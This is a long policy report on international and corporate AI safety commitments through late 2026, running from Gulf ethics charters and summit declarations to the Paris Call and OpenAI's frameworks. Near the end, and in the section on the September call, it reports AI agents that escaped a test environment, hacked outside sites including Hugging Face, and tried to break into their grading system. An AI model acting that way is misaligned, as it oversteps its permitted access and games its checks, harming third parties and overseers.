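The Vatican cannot supply the missing institutions on its own. The AI commission that Leo approved in May has no authority over companies. Its job is to coordinate the Holy See's own departments and academies, seven of which sent representatives to the first meeting, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026).

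### The UAE, Saudi Arabia and the Digital Cooperation Organization

The UAE could create such an authority by decree, but its AI charter does not do so. Most of the twelve principles in *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describe what the government values without telling developers what to change. The UAE "aims to address" algorithmic bias, for example, and "places great importance on safety".

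The safety principle is the firmest. Under it, all AI systems should comply with the "highest safety standards", and the country "encourages" people to modify or remove systems that pose risks. But the charter doesn't identify the standards, and developers can decline to modify or remove their systems. The last principle concerns compliance with treaties and local laws, which companies within their scope must already obey.

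The charter describes a "guiding framework" and names no body to check compliance and no penalty. The law firm Pinsent Masons advised businesses to evaluate whether the principles apply to them, which is sensible advice because the charter doesn't define which companies it covers. The charter also supports a strategy to make the UAE a leading nation in AI by 2031, and one of its twelve principles is "technological excellence". The UAE government later extended the charter into a policy on its international position on AI, which is more useful for diplomacy than for safety engineering.

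Saudi Arabia has gone further. The government's AI agency, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), has seven ethics principles that cover familiar subjects, including fairness, privacy and "humanity", but their compliance procedures are more unusual. An organisation that adopts the principles must appoint a Responsible AI Officer and an AI System Assessor, according to LegalcommunityMENA, and assess its own compliance. It may also register with SDAIA, which can award "motivational badges" for compliance and progress, according to LexisNexis' *Saudi Arabia*.

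Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, notes that the principles describe SDAIA as the "regulatory, supervisory, and enforcement authority", so formally there is an outside body to check compliance. But registration is optional, the organisation makes the first assessment itself, and the only consequence in these accounts is a reward. A badge may influence customers, but it gives a company that would score badly no reason to register.

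The principles are not very precise either. LexisNexis reports that the latest version specifies ISO 23894, an international standard on AI risk, but CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* finds that the Saudi system does not formally incorporate any international AI standard. A company can probably use the standard as a guide for its self-assessment rather than a test it must pass.

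In 2026 SDAIA added a national framework for managing AI risks. It covers large language models and applies to all government and private organisations, but Mondaq's *What Saudi Arabia's AI Risk Management Framework Means For Organisations* describes it as a governance tool without performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. Organisations rate each risk by combining its likelihood with its impact, according to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption*. This works reasonably well for the framework's own example, a ministry that uses a model to draft internal reports, because the ministry can count errors and estimate their impact. The method is much less suited to loss of control, where the impact could be enormous and experts disagree about the likelihood by orders of magnitude, so two honest assessors could put the same risk at opposite ends of the scale.

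SDAIA has also drafted a Responsible AI Policy, which is closer to a rule. The draft, open for consultation from 3 April to 3 May 2026, would require developers to design systems for privacy, transparency and safety, and would cover companies, public bodies and individuals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026). The consultancy Access Partnership sees a move from high-level principles towards day-to-day governance in *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026). SDAIA does not appear to have adopted the policy yet. If it does so with penalties, that would support the view that Gulf ethics codes are early drafts of statutes.

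The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, wrote the most detailed of these texts, the *DCO Principles for Ethical AI* (2025). The organization's members include the monarchies of Saudi Arabia, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Oman, Qatar and Bahrain (which also signed the Paris Call), as well as several republics. The document has seven principles, and the explanations under them contain many duties. Developers and deployers "must" tell users when they are dealing with an AI system, test it continuously, look for bias in their data and identify the people responsible for its results.

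The DCO text also covers "black box" systems, whose workings are hard to explain directly and which the Rome Call addresses only with the words "in principle". It says developers of such systems should explain outcomes instead and document quality checks. A frontier developer could do this, but an explanation of outcomes gives an affected person less basis for challenging a decision than the real reasons for it would.

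None of this language creates a legal duty. The principles are "not intended to be restrictive", and under a disclaimer at the front, the document is for "general informational purposes only" and the DCO may change or remove its content without notice. The DCO provides a risk-assessment tool, the AI Ethics Evaluator, and leaves governments to build their own frameworks. The principles would therefore affect a developer only if a member state adopted them, and each state may adapt them to its own priorities.

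### Moral, ceremonial and ruling authority

Royal and papal texts on AI can have similar wording, but the people who issue them have very different means of getting a company to comply.

| | Power to bind companies by law | Stake in AI companies | What a company risks by ignoring him |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pope (moral authority) | Only inside Vatican City | No AI industry of his own | Criticism, and the trust of some believers |
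| The British king (ceremonial authority) | None | None as head of state | Embarrassment |
| A Gulf ruler (ruling authority) | Wide, within his own country | State funds own or finance AI companies | Possibly contracts, licences and investment |

The Pope's influence works through the world's 1.4 billion or so Catholics, who include legislators, investors and engineers at AI companies. Some of them may act on an encyclical when their employers would not. It is hard to guess how many, because plenty of Catholics disregard popes on more personal subjects, such as contraception. The Pope's advantage is that when he says developers should put the common good before profit, nobody can suspect him of protecting an AI company of his own.

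Gulf rulers have the opposite combination. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, chairs both the cabinet and the sovereign wealth fund that owns Humain, the kingdom's main AI company. In August 2026 the cabinet approved the statute of an AI ethics centre in Riyadh, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026). In Abu Dhabi, the state-backed fund MGX has invested in OpenAI. A ruler in this position could impose a safety practice on a company he owns without passing a law. But a strict rule would cost him money and might send foreign developers to a neighbour with looser rules.

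Gulf states could most obviously give their principles force through procurement, by buying only from companies that follow them, or through licensing, by requiring companies to get approval to operate. There is little evidence that they have done either with these texts. According to Agent Liability, an unsigned website on AI regulation, Saudi public bodies, and financial firms supervised by the central bank, use contracts to pass AI governance duties on to their suppliers. This is plausible, since large customers often do so, but a published tender or contract clause would be much better evidence.

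Dubai offers a firmer example of binding principles. Since 2023, Regulation 10 of the data protection rules in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own laws, has required AI systems that process personal data to follow principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. The regulation is older than the UAE's charter, so the charter cannot have prompted it. It covers only personal data within one zone, which leaves out most of what makes frontier AI dangerous.

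## What have governments proposed?

Governments first proposed general values similar to those in the Rome Call and the Gulf charters. They turned to frontier AI in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. By 2025 their summits dealt mainly with investment and wider access. Governments returned to testing and control in the autumn of 2026, after several companies disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other organisations.

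### From common values to frontier risks

In May 2019, all 36 OECD members and six other countries adopted the OECD's AI principles, the first agreed between governments. The five principles concern inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. The OECD also made five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and skills.

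A month later in Osaka, the leaders of the G20 (the largest economies, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia) welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's and called them "non-binding". Governments that disagree deeply about human rights could accept a text that mentions those rights, because each government decides for itself what respecting them requires.

Under the OECD's safety principle, AI systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable use and misuse. This suits a credit-scoring program better than a frontier model, whose developer may discover some of its abilities only after release. In May 2024 the OECD's members added that people should, where appropriate, be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

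By then the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had written guidance that was closer to instructions for developers. Its Hiroshima Process produced eleven guiding principles in October 2023, along with a code of conduct that explains how to apply them. Under these, developers should test models before and after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. The risks in the code include biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The G7 only asked developers to pay attention to self-replicating AI, which the Dumfries House drafters made a red line three years later. The code is voluntary, but companies can now report publicly on how they apply it.

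The Bletchley summit opened two days after the G7 published the code. China, which had no part in the Hiroshima Process, joined the United States in a declaration recognising that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration gave their developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The governments promised little beyond studying the risks together, developing their own policies and meeting again. The summit's most lasting result may be the government institutes for testing frontier models that Britain and the United States announced around the same time. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), gave the warning behind Britain's proposals of November 2026.

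### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the February 2025 summit and changed its name from "AI Safety" to "AI Action". Researchers and companies who wanted to present work on security threats or safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around Paris, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Macron meanwhile announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France.

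The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets six priorities, including narrowing digital divides, reducing market concentration, promoting good jobs and making AI environmentally sustainable. Its practical measures include a platform for public-interest AI, research networks to study AI's effects on work, and an observatory for AI's energy use. It lists safety among the qualities AI should have ("open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy") but does not specify which tests developers should run. The statement covers only non-military uses of AI.

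About 60 countries signed. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) counted 58, including China, and later reports gave 60 or 61. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the French presidency had said more countries might sign in the hours after the event, which probably explains the difference.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement for almost opposite reasons. The US gave no immediate explanation, but Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off. Macron answered that AI needs rules to move forward, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported that the British government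 complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and left out national security. In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion found Britain's reason more sensible and the American one baffling, since the statement required almost nothing. Olson wanted the summit to turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into required safety tests and to set a deadline for binding international law.

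The United States and Britain rejoined the signatories at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, which is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries and widening access to computing power, data and skills. On security, it relies largely on voluntary measures by industry. Britain's earlier complaint about a lack of practical clarity would apply to much of this text too, so its wish to stay on good terms with India and the United States may have influenced its decision more than the wording did.

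The table shows how four governments responded to five of these texts, including two from late 2026. The last two remained open to new signatories.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
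| Britain | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only ones that both the United States and China accepted, and neither contains a definite request to developers. The texts with more demanding requests have fewer powerful supporters.

### The September call

The presidents and prime ministers who returned to the subject of AI safety in 2026 mostly led smaller or middle-sized powers. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN General Assembly. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they had the support of 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, the UAE and the European Commission.

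The leaders based their main argument on the summer's incidents. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar cases, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. By September some AI executives were themselves calling for a slowdown, though the leaders did not go that far.

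The signatories asked companies for transparent safety protocols, "mandatory" testing before deployment, and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. Testing will remain voluntary unless the signatories pass laws at home to require it, which several of them could do without waiting for others. Their other main demand, highlighted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, is that UN members consider creating an international oversight body. It would write standards, make verification possible and convene governments once AI systems pass certain capability thresholds.

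Such a threshold would trigger a meeting, not a halt in development. This power is modest but may be useful, because governments currently have no agreed point at which they must discuss a new capability. The call leaves the thresholds to later negotiations. Until governments define them, they could still be arguing about whether a model had crossed one when the developer finished training the next.

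### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, Macron convened about 50 politicians, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Many of them had already talked at the G7 summit in Évian in June. After that summit, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said that "the consensus was we need something", SecurityWeek reported. The Paris meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. The Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which is easy to confuse with the summit statement of February 2025.

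The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signers below. The other column draws on the French presidency's account of who took part, as reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

| | Signed | Took part but not on the list of signers |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United States (through its Treasury secretary) |
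| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face (United States); Mistral AI (France); Cohere (Canada); Black Forest Labs (Germany); Domyn (Italy); Synthesia (Britain); Sakana AI (Japan) | None named |
| Other organisations | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | The UN and the OECD |

Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the declaration's endorsers, but the Canadian government's list does not. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That may be why Japan did not endorse it.

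Only a few of the ten companies work at the frontier. Synthesia makes video avatars, and Black Forest Labs makes image models. Google and Meta are not among the ten, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes, although Meta's chief AI officer had been at Évian. Macron's claim in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) to have secured "commitments from everyone" is therefore somewhat overstated. It holds for the signers, but several governments took part without signing.

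The signers' first promise is a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and test methods. It would focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signers also agreed to publish "non-sensitive" results in a standard format and create a public repository. This would help outsiders compare models, because when two companies test for the same danger in different ways, the better result may not mean the safer model. But the most important results, such as how far a model can help someone make a pathogen, are also the most likely to count as sensitive.

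The firmest commitment in the Paris Call is to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Those authorities would oversee compliance, and independent third parties would evaluate it. This provides the delegation that the Dumfries House Principles lack, but its effect depends on which authority is competent and what it has decided. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the government of their home country, the United States, did not. If no American authority sets safety standards for frontier models, the commitment would require nothing of these companies at home. In Europe the AI Act imposes duties, but those duties already applied to the companies before they signed.

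The signers also promised to improve early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control, and to consider a dedicated international mechanism. Governments plan confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could matter a good deal because a developer's staff are often the only people who know that something has gone wrong inside the company.

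Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* compares the reporting plan to civil aviation, where investigators use a black box to reconstruct a crash. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a record of its instructions, the tools it used and its intermediate decisions. Aviation also has agreed definitions of an accident, and states have a duty to investigate. The signers of the Paris Call still have to agree on how to classify an AI incident. Without a shared classification, a company that reports every strange action by an agent will look more dangerous than one that reports only those that caused damage outside the company.

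Developers also undertook to set up ways of interrupting their models. This is more concrete than asking that people stay in control, but it doesn't settle when a model should be interrupted. No international authority could order a company to stop a model, and Diario Huarpe adds that a system running on many servers is hard to shut down. Interruption is also difficult for signers such as Mistral, which publishes the weights of some models so that anyone can download and run them. A developer can withdraw its own service but can't reliably stop the copies. Earlier in the year, G7 ministers had linked openness in AI with innovation and wider access, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*, so governments want both openness and the ability to stop models, and these aims partly conflict.

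Developers' remaining duties are to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to help qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and to strengthen internal oversight. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. ABC Color reports that this is meant both to protect victims and to give companies legal certainty. These aims can also conflict, since a legal cap on damages may give companies the most certainty but limit what victims can recover.

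The text has no penalties or deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with everything in the text but told Global News that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". He was probably too pessimistic about the repository, which needs cooperation more than enforcement. His objection is much stronger for the promise to interrupt a model, because a company might have to give up revenue to keep that promise.

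The Élysée's official copy of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification", which means checking that a party has done what it says, among the matters that need urgent results. The official Canadian copy leaves the word out. The omission could be a clerical slip, but rivals would need verification more than any other part of the agreement to trust one another.

### Britain's four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

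Britain, which did not sign in Paris, is preparing a text of its own. On 30 November Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He wants nations to accept that people must always keep control of AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails to put this into effect:

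1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors.

The second and third would be the easiest to turn into rules, because a regulator can require a report or an inspection. The fourth is an aspiration. The first is the most important, but it may currently be impossible to guarantee, judging by the AISI letter that Burnham relied on.

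AISI wrote that AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its conclusion that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The institute remained "highly uncertain" about this. It was firmer about current safety techniques, which it said have "significant limitations", and found "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Its judgement of those techniques is enough to justify the guardrails, even if self-improvement is not near.

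AISI has also measured how long a cyber task AI can complete by itself. That length was at first doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, and later models were improving faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Burnham also told MPs that the authorities had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise in reports is weaker evidence than AISI's tests, because organisations may have become more alert to AI.

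For now, the third guardrail depends on the companies' consent. The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The government replied that it works closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Both accounts can be true, and together they show that AISI tests what developers choose to hand over. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. A government with a large market could do that by law without an international agreement, but so far Burnham has only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help.

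The government has proposed stricter reporting rules for the possible victims of AI than for its developers. Under a cyber security bill, providers of essential services such as energy and water would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines. The guardrails specify only that AI developers should be "quick" to report incidents.

Burnham hopes to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait a year to act. AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. These could give the compact the precision that the guardrails lack, and are probably what developers should watch most closely.

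The G20 has an advantage over the Paris Call because it includes both the United States and China. But the group normally works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the text. Members were able to agree on the Osaka principles because they were general. In 2025 most of the other members backed a declaration in Johannesburg despite an American boycott and Argentina's refusal to endorse it. Britain could therefore in theory proceed without the United States, but a compact on frontier AI would then achieve much less, because most frontier developers are based there.

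The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, has set a similar timetable. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His deadline falls four days before the Manchester summit, so the two efforts could reinforce each other if governments want them to. Darren Jones, a former British minister, has gone further by calling for a multinational treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. The Council of Europe needed five years to produce a convention for a much more like-minded group, so anything the UN or the G20 agrees by November 2027 will almost certainly be soft law.

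### Why the United States resists constraints

The Trump administration bases its case on competition. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. On this view, rules slow down the companies that obey them, so if American developers obey and Chinese ones do not, China will take the lead and gain the power to decide how everyone else uses AI. By this reasoning, a well-meant agreement could make the world less safe.

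The administration also distrusts the international bodies that would write the rules. The plan accuses them of promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

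The argument is stronger against some constraints than others. A developer that paused training would lose its lead if rivals carried on. Publishing test results in a standard format would set it back far less, and a company that reports a dangerous flaw early may save its competitors, including American ones, from the same mistake. The fear that China would cheat is at least as much a reason to work on verification, which the September call asked for, as it is to refuse talks. Supporters of the American position can reply that nobody has yet shown how to verify what a rival does inside its data centres, and that a promise China could break unnoticed is worse than no promise at all.

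The administration does support some testing. The same plan directs a government centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers. The administration therefore accepts part of what the Paris Call asks for, provided that Americans do the evaluating and no foreign body has a say. The Treasury secretary's presence in Paris suggests that the administration at least wants to know what others are planning.

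### What China asks for

China presents itself as the supporter of global governance. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, under which humans should always keep control of AI and governments should test and assess systems by level of risk. Under it, developers should also make AI more explainable and predictable, improve the accuracy of their data, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. These principles go a little beyond the OECD's, but the initiative sets no tests or thresholds. China's domestic rules are much firmer. Companies that offer generative AI to the public there must pass security assessments, which also cover political content.

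The rest of the initiative is about access to technology. China wants all countries to have equal rights to develop AI. It opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. These objections are plainly aimed at American export controls on advanced chips. Poorer countries have reason to agree, because they too depend on a few foreign suppliers. In July 2025 China added an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

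A preference for the UN over small groups could explain why China did not sign the Paris Call, which six states and a group of mostly Western companies agreed to. It does not explain China's absence from the September call, which asked for an institution under the UN. An institution with powers of verification might seek to inspect Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese government may dislike that as much as the American government does.

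The United States and China have agreed on narrower points. In 2024 each supported the other's UN resolution on AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear statement bound no AI developer, but it was more specific than most of the broader declarations because it specified one decision and who must make it. Senior American and Chinese officials met again on 20 September 2026, ahead of a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, and pledged further talks on AI safety.

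## What have AI companies and their leaders promised?

Developers have made promises in statements of company purpose, in commitments that governments negotiated, and in safety frameworks, which are the most detailed. In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of the largest companies disagreed in public about whether they should all slow down.

### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. The Charter states that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to avoid uses of AI that harm people or "unduly concentrate power". It also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because safety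 advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. In the Charter's most unusual promise, it therefore committed to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

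Companies rarely promise to help a competitor win, and the clause is precise for a text of this kind because it includes a probability. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values and how likely the rival was to succeed, so it could distrust every competitor and keep competing to the end without breaking its promise. OpenAI nevertheless treated the clause as a real safeguard for years. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, alongside a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

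In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new list. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, names five:

- democratization, or keeping power over AI out of the hands of a few
- empowerment, or giving users wide freedom in how they use it
- universal prosperity
- resilience, or working with others against new risks such as engineered pathogens
- adaptability, or changing position as OpenAI learns more

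The promise to stop competing is not among them. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer rival. This is probably right in practice, although Altman did not formally withdraw the promise and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

The nearest replacement is a sentence under the principle of resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the old clause because it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead, but weaker because OpenAI wrote "we commit" in 2018 and Altman wrote "we expect" in 2026. Under adaptability, he promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he did not mention the earlier promise to stop competing or explain why he left it out.

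### What companies promised governments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated with them. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple followed in July 2024, the "additional major voluntary commitment" in the title of the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised to:

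- test models before release, with outside experts as well as their own staff, for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights from thieves
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- develop ways, such as watermarks, to show that AI made a picture or recording
- publish what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
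- give priority to research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Outsiders can check whether a company published a report or opened a channel for reporting flaws, but they can hardly check whether it gave "priority" to research. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they added no obligations for GPT-4 or its competitors. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering the same issues took effect, which suggests that both sides saw them as a stopgap.

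A company could keep all eight promises and still release a model that had failed its tests. Ten months later, in Seoul, 16 companies made a promise about that case. They included China's Zhipu, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, Elon Musk's xAI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

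Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced. It would also explain how its safeguards would keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. The companies were to publish all this in safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. They promised to assign people and money to the work and to be open about how they carried it out, as Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains.

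The companies' strongest promise is to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if, "in the extreme", no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The word "develop" extends the promise to models that a company would only use internally. A company can't test a model before it exists, so it can keep the promise about development only by forecasting what a training run will produce, or by testing the model partway through and being willing to stop.

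The companies also set the thresholds themselves, with advice from "trusted actors" that include their home governments only "as appropriate". A company could therefore set its threshold so high that it would never have to act on the promise.

### How a safety framework works

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a company turns these promises into a procedure. Google and Anthropic have comparable documents.

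1. **Capability.** OpenAI chooses which abilities to track. In this version they are helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI systems. A risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either too sudden or too lasting to repair afterwards.
2. **Threshold.** Each ability has two levels. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to somebody with only basic training who wants to make a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.
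3. **Test.** Staff run automated tests that are cheap enough to repeat often. If the results are worrying, they go on to slower work, such as attempts by biologists to get dangerous help from the model.
4. **Safeguard.** A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. These might include training it to refuse, monitoring conversations for dangerous requests, banning users and protecting the weights. A model at "Critical" needs safeguards during development as well.
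5. **Decision.** A group of OpenAI employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and the board can overrule them.

OpenAI went through these steps in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definite proof that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it treated the model as "High" as a precaution, added the safeguards and released it. A threshold in such a framework therefore usually adds requirements to a release rather than preventing it. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, since a ban on releasing capable models would also keep them from doctors and vaccine researchers.

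The tests are a weaker part of OpenAI's promise, because the company cannot ask novices to make a real pathogen. It has to infer the danger from exams, simulations and harmless laboratory tasks. A model might do well on these and be little help in practice, or the reverse. When the evidence is ambiguous, OpenAI's own staff decide, and the company wants to sell the model.

The 2025 framework also says that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say so publicly, and judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with those conditions, the clause contrasts sharply with the 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI promised to give way to a careful competitor.

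Some companies have more than one framework. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for a California law, SB 53, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another that it actually uses. The split may be innocent, since a company has good reason to promise a regulator only what it is sure it can do. But outsiders need to know which document applies when the two differ.

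### Amodei's case for slowing down

By the summer of 2026 many people inside the companies doubted that such procedures could keep up. In July more than 1,200 employees signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

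Amodei had already asked for stricter law in June. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency rules. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted outside experts to test frontier models and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous ones. He based the proposal on the American aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft designs before airlines can use them. Anthropic proposed to apply the rules only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

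In September, Amodei (2026) went further and asked the industry to slow down. One of the two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outpace developers' ability to understand and control their systems.

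The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as a worry, not a calculation, and the timing could easily be wrong. His concern doesn't depend on the timing, because capabilities were improving quickly and nobody had shown that behaviour was improving at the same rate.

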